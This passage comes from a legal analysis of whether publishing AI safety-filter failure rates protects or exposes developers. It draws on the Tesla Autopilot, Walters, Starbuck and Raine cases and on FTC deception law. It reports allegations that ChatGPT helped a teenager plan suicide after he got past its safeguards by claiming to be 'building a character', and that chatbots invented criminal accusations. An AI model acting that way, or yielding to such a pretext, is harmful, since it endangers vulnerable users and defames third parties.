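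That reasoning suits some AI products better than others. A hospital that builds a medical assistant on another company's model can test the model, restrict how it is used and train staff. The developer could reasonably give the hospital's engineers a detailed table of failure rates and let them decide what patients need to know. If the deployer is one person who built a companion app over a weekend, the developer has much less reason to expect competent precautions. A developer that offers a chatbot directly to the public has no intermediary to rely on.

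Bystanders can't read any of these warnings. But the Tesla court noted that Florida courts let injured bystanders sue a maker for failing to warn the user, because a better warning might have made the user more careful. Disclosing a filter's failure rate could protect bystanders in the same way if it led a business to supervise an AI agent more closely. It doesn't protect them when the user is trying to cause harm.

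### What a warning proves about the company

A company generally has to warn about dangers it knew or should have known about. New Jersey's highest court applied that rule to drug makers in *Feldman v. Lederle*, a case about an antibiotic that turned a child's teeth grey. Injured people often have to use internal documents to prove that a company knew of a danger. The Martinez family's expert relied partly on a 1976 test that Goodrich ran to produce evidence for lawsuits, which indicated that a mismatched tyre would explode. If a company publishes its filter's failure rate, much of that work is unnecessary, because the company can hardly deny that it knew the filter failed.

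Publishing a failure rate also makes it hard for a developer to call an attack unforeseeable. Florida's consumer-expectations test covers both intended uses and ones the maker could reasonably foresee. A developer that publishes how often people get past its filter by disguising a request has foreseen that people will disguise requests. Florida doesn't make manufacturers insurers against every misuse, so the developer isn't automatically liable for what those people do with the answers, but it would have to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

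Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Florida allows them against carmakers only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla knew that federal crash investigators had recommended in 2017 that driver-assistance systems be limited to the conditions they were designed for. The court found that a jury could consider Tesla reckless for ignoring this advice when it was able to follow it. But knowledge alone may not be enough. A Texas appeals court threw out the punitive damages against Goodrich despite the old patent, the internal test and the earlier lawsuits. A candid warning may also be evidence against recklessness, because it shows that the company did not hide the danger.

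In Florida, a maker has no duty to warn about a danger that is obvious or that the user already understands. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. The court thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash, which was much less obvious, especially when the name and Tesla's advertising suggested that the car could drive itself. Similarly, nearly everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, but probably far fewer people know that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken during a long conversation. General awareness of errors therefore shouldn't excuse a company from disclosing that weakness.

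### Safety devices that sometimes fail

A smoke detector is a safety device that, like a filter, people buy knowing it may not catch everything. In *Mercer v. Pittway Corp* (2000), the Supreme Court of Iowa considered a house fire that had killed a three-year-old boy and severely burned his younger brother. The parents testified that they heard no alarm from the BRK detector outside the upstairs bedrooms. Their experts blamed its ionization design. Ionization detectors respond well to the small smoke particles of a fast, flaming fire, but can be slower to detect the larger particles that smouldering fires usually give off. This fire had burned plastic, which produced large particles.

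BRK sold ionization detectors for $6 to $10, photoelectric detectors, which detect large particles better, for about $20, and combined detectors for about $30. The parents argued that BRK should not have sold the cheapest type as adequate protection on its own. A warning about smouldering fires might have been useful in the shop, where a customer could decide to spend another $20, but it would have been worthless once the detector was installed at the top of the stairs. The father had worked for a business that sold fire safety equipment, where he learned that the ionization type was a good universal detector.

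BRK's detector had passed the industry's standard tests. BRK also retested many of the detectors that customers had returned after complaining that smoke didn't set them off, and none failed. The parents' experts replied that the tests didn't represent real fires well. Critics of AI testing make a similar objection to fixed lists of attacks. BRK had received more than 360 such complaints about smoke detectors, with about 100 million in use. That is fewer than one complaint for every 250,000 detectors, but most detectors never encounter a serious fire, and people who sleep through a small fire may never complain. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many of those detectors had been exposed to smoke.

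The jury assigned half the responsibility to BRK and the rest to the maker of the baby monitor that started the fire. It awarded $8.8 million in compensation and $12.5 million in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed the judgment, ordered a new trial and ruled that the jury should not have considered punitive damages. It objected to the use of several customer complaints that had not been shown to describe similar fires. The case therefore doesn't establish that BRK's detector was defective.

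The Iowa court's similarity rule could limit how people use published failure rates in court. If a company discloses that 2% of deliberate attacks get past its filter, someone injured after an ordinary late-night conversation may struggle to use that figure as proof of a defect that made the filter dangerous for them. Iowa courts require less similarity when the evidence only has to show that the maker knew of a problem, so the figure might still be good evidence of the company's knowledge.

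The Tesla case went further than the smoke-detector case because the verdict has so far survived. In April 2019, McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and when he bent down to find it, the car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

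Tesla had warned of almost exactly this in its manual. It limited automatic steering to highways and similar roads, and said that the cruise control couldn't detect every object and that relying on it to avoid a collision could be fatal. Tesla said in its court papers that it expected drivers to follow its warnings (Fortune, 2025), which is close to the assumption in comment j.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have enforced its own advice. Cadillac's system would not switch on outside the roads it was designed for, while Autopilot would. Tesla's system for catching inattentive drivers was easy to defeat. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, that system had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. Each time, he could turn Autopilot back on by shifting into park and then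 drive. A company that records 23 lockouts has unusually good evidence that its warnings aren't working on that driver.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla still owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If McGee had been the one injured, the same split would have left him with nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who were mostly at fault. The warnings may well have shifted responsibility to the driver, but they could not have shifted any to Benavides. Similarly, an AI company can expect a clear warning to help it more against a claim by a user who disregarded it than against a claim by a stranger whom that user's AI agent harmed.

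The verdict may still be overturned. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld it and Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026. The Chamber has asked the appeals court to throw out the award, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. How courts treat industry standards matters for filters too. If a design is reasonable whenever most competitors use something similar, companies could avoid liability by all using weak filters. But if one company's best system sets the standard for everyone, smaller companies may be unable to meet it.

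### A filter that misses 2%

These rules apply to a chatbot only if the law treats it as a product. Autopilot came with a car, so Tesla could hardly argue that it wasn't one. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet can argue that it provides a service, or that the chatbot's answers are speech. Courts are already discussing the warning rules in chatbot cases. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a May 2025 decision in a suit against a chatbot company, for the rule that people who know a product's risks can't blame a missing warning. That citation doesn't settle which chatbots count as products, or in which states.

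Suppose a court does treat a chatbot as a product. Its filter should step in during 50,000 conversations about suicide each year, and the company prominently discloses that the filter misses 2% of them, or 1,000. If one miss in 100 contributes to a death or serious injury, 10 people are harmed each year. A better filter would miss 0.5%, or 250, and would prevent 7.5 of those harms a year on average.

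In one version of the story, the better filter costs $5 million a year, including the value of the harmless conversations it wrongly blocks, or about $670,000 for each death or serious injury prevented. A jury would very likely call that filter a reasonable alternative. The disclosure might defeat a claim for failure to warn if it also explained what could happen when the filter fails, but the design claim would survive under comment l. A court that followed *Hickerson* might rule for the company, but the company would first have to explain what users could have done to stay safe.

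The injured person would still have to prove that the better filter would probably have prevented this particular harm. If it catches everything the old filter caught, the share of the old filter's misses that it would also catch is

1 − (new miss rate ÷ old miss rate) = 1 − (0.5% ÷ 2%) = 75%.

That is well above the more-likely-than-not threshold. If the better filter still missed 1.2%, the share would be only 40%, and the statistics alone would favour the company, even though the better filter would prevent four harms a year. Published rates can therefore support a design claim most easily when the alternative would at least halve the misses. In other cases, lawyers could run the actual conversation through the better filter to see whether it intervenes, but the company would have to preserve the conversation and provide access to the filter. The result would be much like the testimony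 that a stronger bead would have kept Martinez's tyre from exploding.

In the other version, the only way to reach 0.5% is to block so many harmless conversations that the total cost is $300 million a year, or $40 million for each harm prevented. Many juries would find that unreasonable. The company's warning then matters much more, because under comment l an adequate warning would normally be enough. A bare "2%" on a web page probably wouldn't be adequate, but a clear explanation of the danger might be, if users received it before they started relying on the chatbot.

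If the warning is adequate, the company would probably owe nothing for the 10 people harmed each year. This result is easier to defend than if a cheap fix existed, because the company is not using disclosure to avoid a repair it should have made. But some of those people would have been in no state to use the warning, so their families would bear the losses from a risk that neither they nor the company could reasonably have removed.

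A company without a better filter may still have a reasonable alternative. The design claims against Tesla concerned where drivers could use Autopilot and how easily they could switch it back on, and didn't depend on a system that could detect every parked car. A chatbot company could likewise end very long conversations about suicide, bring in a human counsellor or keep children off the service. Each of these has drawbacks that a jury would have to weigh. If the only remaining alternative were to stop offering chatbots, courts would probably leave that decision to lawmakers. Hoffman (2016) quotes a note in the third Restatement to that effect about widely used dangerous products, which can still be defective if their warnings are poor.

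Whether a warning is enough can also change quickly. Goodrich was still selling its old bead about 15 years after the technology for a better one became widely available. Texas's evidence rules at the time let the jury hear that Goodrich had since adopted the better bead in other tyres. The fall in wrongful blocking between Anthropic's two generations of classifiers suggests that filters improve much faster. A company that could show one year that a stricter filter would block too many innocent people may need new evidence the next.

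## Disclaimers and terms of use as a defence in lawsuits over AI

A company that gave a poor warning can still argue that the injured person accepted the risk, or caused the harm by breaking the company's rules. OpenAI has made both arguments in court. Its disclaimers helped it win a defamation case, but nobody in that case believed the false statement or lost anything because of it.

### Agreeing to a risk in advance

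Lawyers call the first argument assumption of risk. It is express when someone agrees to bear a risk, usually in writing, as gym members do when they sign a release. It is implied when someone knows about a danger and chooses to face it, as when a passenger gets into a car with a driver they know is drunk.

A valid release can defeat a claim completely, but courts limit what it covers. According to *CACI No. 451. Affirmative Defense*, a model instruction for California juries, people can agree in advance not to sue over ordinary negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). The release fails if the company was grossly negligent or the contract violates public policy, and California's Civil Code doesn't let anyone contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. A jury may also have to decide whether the parties made a contract at all.

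These limits affect a company that discloses its filter's failure rate. Disclosure makes it harder to accuse the company of fraud. But if the company knows its filter often fails and does nothing about it, it is easier to accuse of gross negligence, and the published rate helps prove what it knew.

Implied assumption of risk usually has a smaller effect. California courts often treat it as a form of comparative fault, in which the jury divides responsibility between the parties and the injured person receives

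payment = damages × (1 − injured person's share of fault).

The law firm Shouse Law gives the example of George, who insists on renting a pressure washer after Hank tells him it has been sparking. The sparks burn George, and he has $10,000 in medical bills. If the jury finds him half at fault, he receives $5,000. If George had signed a valid release and Hank had committed only ordinary negligence, George would receive nothing.

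Some lawyers want to merge assumption of risk entirely into comparative fault. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, a law review article, argues against this because consenting to a risk is different from being at fault. That distinction seems right for AI. A novelist who chooses a loosely filtered chatbot to help with a violent plot has accepted a risk without being careless. Someone who gives an AI agent a bank password without reading the warnings has been careless, but hasn't knowingly accepted a risk.

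Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues that assumption of risk shouldn't apply to harms from AI, partly because many people aren't fully aware of the dangers. This is a good argument for most people who use a chatbot at home, but a weaker one for a business that receives detailed attack rates, negotiates a contract and employs engineers who understand both.

### A false accusation that nobody believed

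Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the foundation was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had seen ChatGPT make things up before. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

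Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes them.

The court decided that the summary wasn't defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as fact without checking it. Riehl had received repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the lawsuit was more recent than the information the model had.

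The court also found that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make false statements. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them, and Walters didn't rebut this.

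Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He couldn't recover punitive damages either, partly because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The warning contributed to two of these findings, since it made Riehl's disbelief reasonable and counted as part of OpenAI's care. It also seems to have worked, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT invents things and checked a suspicious claim, and the false accusation went no further. Walters never received the warning and could not have acted on it, but he benefited from Riehl's caution.

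Suppose instead that an employer asks ChatGPT about a job applicant, sees the same caveat, believes a false accusation of theft and hires someone else. The applicant has lost a job because of a statement they never saw, on a service they may never have used. If the caveat makes the employer's belief unreasonable as a matter of law, the applicant has no claim against OpenAI, and the disclaimer has excused the company without protecting anyone.

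The Georgia ruling doesn't go that far, because it relied on Riehl's own experience as well as the warnings. But Goldman points out on his blog that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers alone are enough. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes Walters's reasonable reply that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and people expect research tools to provide facts. Inforrm, a media law blog, adds that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. Readers find a general caveat less convincing as errors become rarer, so the errors that remain may do more damage.

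The finding about negligence is more useful to companies that publish failure rates. By the court's reasoning, a company that says its filter misses 2% of harmful requests hasn't admitted negligence, because a careful company's filter might miss 2% too. But Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done. A better-prepared plaintiff could compare the filter with a competitor's, or with a better version the company had tested and decided not to use.

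### When readers do believe the answer

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation in Delaware. He alleges that Google's AI tools repeatedly invented crimes and accusations against him, including sexual assault, and that he had been asking Google to correct such statements since December 2023. He says one person told him they believed he had taken part in the January 2021 US Capitol riot because of a Google AI tool's output.

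In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google pointed out that its AI tools come with a disclaimer about accuracy, but its motion to dismiss argued instead that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication, damages or actual malice. Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in July and let the case continue. At this stage a judge has to accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the decision doesn't establish that they are. It also leaves the effect of the disclaimer undecided.

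Starbuck claims that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from Google's own AI. Google objects, fairly, that he can hardly rely on a figure from a system he accuses of making things up. But if the audience were close to that size and only 1% believed what they read, about 28,000 people would have a false belief about him.

Starbuck's complaints to Google also distinguish his case from Walters's. A letter from his lawyers would give Google notice of particular mistakes that it could try to stop, while a general disclaimer to readers shows only that the company knows its system makes mistakes.

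A German court has dealt with the disclaimer more directly. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable in May 2026 and issued an interim injunction. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court rejected Google's argument that people can verify what they read, and treated the overviews as new content of Google's own, unlike a list of search results.

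ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court also found that a disclaimer telling users to check the overview didn't protect Google. The court held Google responsible partly because only Google could correct the system. Google has said it will appeal. The ruling may not show how a German court would treat a claim for damages, because an order to stop repeating a falsehood demands less of a company than paying for the harm it caused. But the Munich court's reasoning is closer to the ladder with a weak rung. Readers could sometimes catch an error, but only Google, not the publishing house, could change what they saw.

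### False advice that injures the reader

Defamation law protects reputations, and a false statement that nobody believes doesn't damage one. But someone physically injured by following bad medical advice believed it enough to act on it, and they are still injured even if a more sceptical person would have known better. The loss is also usually obvious, so the Georgia court's third ground would rarely help the company.

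Two lawsuits raise this problem. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that their daughter died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

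There is a stronger case for letting a disclaimer shift responsibility for medical advice than for defamation of a stranger, because the reader bears the risk and can call a pharmacist before changing a dose. A jury might reduce the damages awarded to a patient who ignored a clear caveat, but it should give the caveat less weight if the chatbot discouraged the patient from seeing a doctor. A short reminder under the chat window is unlikely to outweigh a long, confident and personal answer that contradicts it.

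OpenAI could also use the Georgia court's reasoning to argue that a mistake doesn't prove negligence. But if a court treats the chatbot as a product, an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence and can claim that a better-designed chatbot would have refused to write a medication schedule.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it eventually gave him encouragement and practical help in planning his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

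The Raines claim that ChatGPT's design was defective because it was less safe than consumers would expect and its dangers outweighed its benefits. They say OpenAI's guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, but that OpenAI replaced them in May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The new instructions were to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, they say, OpenAI moved suicide from its list of prohibited topics to a section urging extra care. The safer design they propose would restore the refusals and automatically end dangerous conversations.

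A flat refusal may not be safer, because a person in despair might feel abandoned by a chatbot that says only "I can't answer that." The 2024 instructions also told ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions, and that it works with more than 90 physicians on how the models should respond. The Raines cite clinicians who recommended a middle course, in which the chatbot immediately says that it is not human and can't provide the needed support, and directs the user to people who can.

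Another allegation may be harder for OpenAI to answer. The Raines say its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If so, the failure came after the classifier had detected the danger, and parents could not have learned about it from a published miss rate, even a very low one.

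The Raines also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users about emotional dependence, the limits of its safety features and the special danger to minors. They argue that adequate warnings would have let them prevent or monitor their son Adam's use. It is more plausible that his parents would have acted on a warning than that Adam would have, but they still have to show that one would have made a difference. OpenAI could argue that a warning probably wouldn't have helped, since product warnings usually change behaviour only modestly. The Raines can testify about what they would have done, as MacDonald did about the contraceptive pill, and most parents would presumably take a warning about suicide more seriously than a label on drain cleaner.

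The weak evidence that warnings work makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that a disclaimer kept users safe, and for the Raines to argue that a missing one caused the death. The family's design claim avoids this difficulty because a chatbot can end a dangerous conversation whether or not anyone has read a warning.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused it. OpenAI said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed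 more context.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI says he also broke its rules requiring parental permission and prohibiting users from bypassing safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

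"Unforeseeable" looks like the weakest word in OpenAI's list. A company that forbids using its chatbot for suicide, and trains the chatbot to respond when people mention suicide, has foreseen that some people will. "Unauthorised" is more accurate, but a prohibition does little to protect someone who intends to die, because losing an account is no deterrent. Tesla similarly told drivers to use Autopilot on highways but let them switch it on elsewhere. The Raines allege that OpenAI likewise had no meaningful way to verify users' ages.

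The rule against bypassing safeguards deserves more weight because it concerns something the user did. According to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a copy of an NBC News report, the parents say Adam easily got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". A jury could see that as deliberate evasion and reduce the damages. It could also conclude that such a simple excuse shouldn't be enough to get past a filter protecting teenagers, particularly after the user has repeatedly described his own suicidal thoughts.

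OpenAI's terms also say that people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and must not rely on its output as their only source of truth. This comes closest to an express assumption of risk, but it fits the Raines' claims badly. They say ChatGPT encouraged Adam and gave him information that worked, not that he was harmed by believing something false. The clause also omits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it is hard to see how a user could have knowingly accepted that risk. Adam was a minor, and American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Even if the agreement were valid, the California rule on releases covers only ordinary negligence, and the Raines accuse OpenAI of knowingly weakening its safeguards.

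The referrals are OpenAI's best argument that it warned Adam in a useful way, because they told him what to do when he needed help. But 100 referrals suggest that the system detected the danger repeatedly. After the first few had failed, OpenAI had reason to try something else, as Tesla had when its system kept locking McGee out of Autopilot. How much the referrals help OpenAI will probably depend on what ChatGPT wrote between them.

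The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), approved in October 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to California State Assembly staff. OpenAI's answer in *Raine* makes a separate argument, that the user was to blame. If the law applies, OpenAI can still dispute that ChatGPT caused the death, but it can't defend itself by saying the chatbot acted on its own.

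### An admission made after the harm

On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published its statement that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Adam had died four and a half months earlier. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to publish sooner.

The statement can't have warned Adam or his parents, so it gives OpenAI no defence to their claim. It may help them instead, because OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness. That phrase leaves the date unclear, which is important because the duty to warn depends on what OpenAI knew or could have known when it distributed the product.

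If OpenAI knew about the weakness before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it sold a product with a hidden danger, and the Raines would have a stronger case for punitive damages. If it found out between the launch and April 2025, it could still have warned users. Unlike a tyre maker, which may never hear from a customer again, OpenAI could have shown Adam a notice every time he opened the app and asked him to involve a parent. If it found out only after his death, the Raines would have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the weakness sooner.

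The Raines' amended complaint discusses in detail the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on August 7, 2025. On tests about self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent single prompts but 73.5% when they held longer conversations. The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. If so, OpenAI could be in trouble for not running a fairly obvious test. If OpenAI did test longer conversations, it may have known about the weakness before Adam Raine died. OpenAI could reply that good methods for simulating long conversations didn't exist in early 2024, or that the test used unusually hard cases, and a jury would need expert evidence to decide.

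The system card appeared 19 days before OpenAI's plain statement. An expert could have worked out from the two scores that GPT-4o's safeguards were weaker in conversation, but hardly any parents would have.

The Raines' lawyers quote the statement as an admission, but elsewhere in the same complaint they call the explanation a distraction. They say Adam's chats show that ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange, and that the real cause was OpenAI's decision to remove the old refusal rule. These positions are compatible, since a filter can start out too weak and also get worse over time. But the lawyers have good reason to be wary, because a company that writes its own admission can admit to what sounds like a technical problem any developer might have, such as safeguards that "degrade", instead of a decision to remove a rule.

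If someone was harmed after August 2025, OpenAI can argue that users could have kept their conversations short, and the injured person can reply that few users read the company's blog. In a separate post, OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

Admitting a weakness also invites scrutiny of how long the company takes to fix it. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT notice risk emerging over time. Announcing this fix in May 2026 makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that the weakness is unavoidable, though it doesn't prove that the company could have built the fix two years earlier. Someone harmed shortly before the update could ask why it came nine months after the admission.

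### The coordinated cases in California

The Raines' lawsuit is now part of a larger proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the cases be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and notes that the judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, among others, and will proceed in San Francisco.

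In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI wrote in late February that it expected the court to assign a judge within days and the families' lawyers to file more cases. The lawyers were still filing in October, when Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix count five new private complaints against OpenAI that week.

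Coordinating the cases lets the families share the work of finding out what OpenAI knew, though it doesn't decide who is right. An internal test from 2024 showing that safeguards weakened in long conversations could matter in nearly every case about GPT-4o. The cases will still differ in what each user saw and whether a warning would have changed what they did.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

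At least one of the coordinated cases involves a murder-suicide, so one of the people who died wasn't the user. A federal lawsuit in Florida raises the same problem on a larger scale. In it, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

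The terms of use are almost irrelevant to people who were shot on a campus. They didn't agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk, and being careful with chatbots couldn't have protected them. OpenAI can argue that the gunman's crime was the real cause, but that argument doesn't depend on what the company disclosed.

A warning to the police about the gunman in particular might have helped. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that when it detects someone planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who may contact the police if the threat is imminent. Whether OpenAI should have contacted the police here depends on what the gunman typed and whether its systems noticed. A duty to report too readily would also have drawbacks, because many people write angry or violent things to a chatbot without planning anything, and police visits could endanger some of them.

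The table sorts the cases by who received a warning and what the person harmed could have done. Apart from *Walters*, the descriptions of harm are mostly allegations.

| Case | Who received a warning | Who suffered the alleged harm | What that person could have done | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | The journalist, repeatedly | Walters, who claimed no loss | Asked for a retraction | OpenAI won |
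| *Starbuck* | Google's users, according to Google | Starbuck | Complained to Google, as he did | Dismissal refused |
| Munich ruling | Readers of the overview | The publishing house | Asked Google or a court to stop it | Injunction; Google plans to appeal |
| Medical advice suits | Presumably the users, through a general caveat | The users | Checked with a doctor or pharmacist | Filed |
| *Raine* | Adam, through referrals; nobody about long conversations | Adam and his family | Followed the referrals, if able; his parents could have stepped in if they had known | Coordinated in San Francisco |
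| Florida State University | At most, the gunman | People who were shot | Nothing involving the chatbot | OpenAI seeks dismissal |

A disclaimer could most fairly reduce what OpenAI owes in the medical cases, because the person who read it could have avoided the harm with a phone call. Yet OpenAI's clearest victory came in *Walters*, where the plaintiff had received no warning. He lost mainly because the false statement had not harmed him, and a company can't use that defence when a family sues over a child's death.

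## When a disclosed figure counts as deceptive

Someone who sues a chatbot company over an injury has to show a loss and connect it to something the company did. Regulators enforcing consumer-protection law can act earlier, because they generally need to show only that the company's statements were likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. A filter's failure rate can mislead people in this way even when the number is correct.

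### What makes a statement deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. Florida's courts define deception under state law in almost the same words.

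In a deception case, the FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was fooled. ANA (2025), a legal outline on AI and influencer marketing, adds that the FTC doesn't have to prove actual injury either. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he had suffered no loss, but the absence of loss would not be a defence to an FTC deception case.

The reasonable-consumer requirement protects companies from liability for silly misreadings. The FTC's example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Most failure rates have more than one plausible meaning, so this rule is a serious problem for companies that disclose them.

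In the earlier example, the filter misses 4.4% of harmful chats, or about 1 in 23. The company could truthfully advertise that the filter "fails in only 1 of every 227,000 chats". A parent might reasonably take this as the chance that the filter fails when their child needs it, and so underestimate that risk by a factor of 10,000.

Whether a figure is deceptive also depends on its audience. If a company aims a claim at children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, and it judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. "2.0% attack success within 15 tries" could adequately inform security engineers but mislead parents.

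The materiality of a claim about a safety filter is rarely in doubt, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims about health or safety as material.

Saying nothing about its filter gives a company some protection, because the FTC accepts that an omission isn't always deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped people. An omission is misleading when it fails to correct a false belief, such as one created by the company's other statements or by people's reasonable expectations. The FTC also holds that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose, and its examples of deception include selling systematically defective products without adequate disclosure. Silence is therefore safest for a company that has never suggested its chatbot is safe, but few companies would want to market a chatbot to families without suggesting that.

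### Small print under a misleading headline

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not be enough either. A company that attracts a customer with a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. This is a problem for chatbot companies, because people see a caveat under the chat window only after they have started using the product.

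A qualification can still work if people notice and understand it. Suppose a company whose chatbot ran on GPT-4o advertised that the chatbot "scored 100% on self-harm safety tests", with a footnote reading "single-turn evaluation". The advertisement would be literally true, but most parents wouldn't understand the footnote. "100% on single messages, 73.5% in longer conversations" would fit in the same headline and give them a much better idea of the risk.

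Under the FTC's approach to advertising, a company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* describes how this guidance developed alongside the deception test. A company that discloses a guessed failure rate for its filter breaks the rule even if the guess turns out to be right.

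A company that advertises a failure rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to support the claim. The tests would have to resemble the use that the advertisement describes.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

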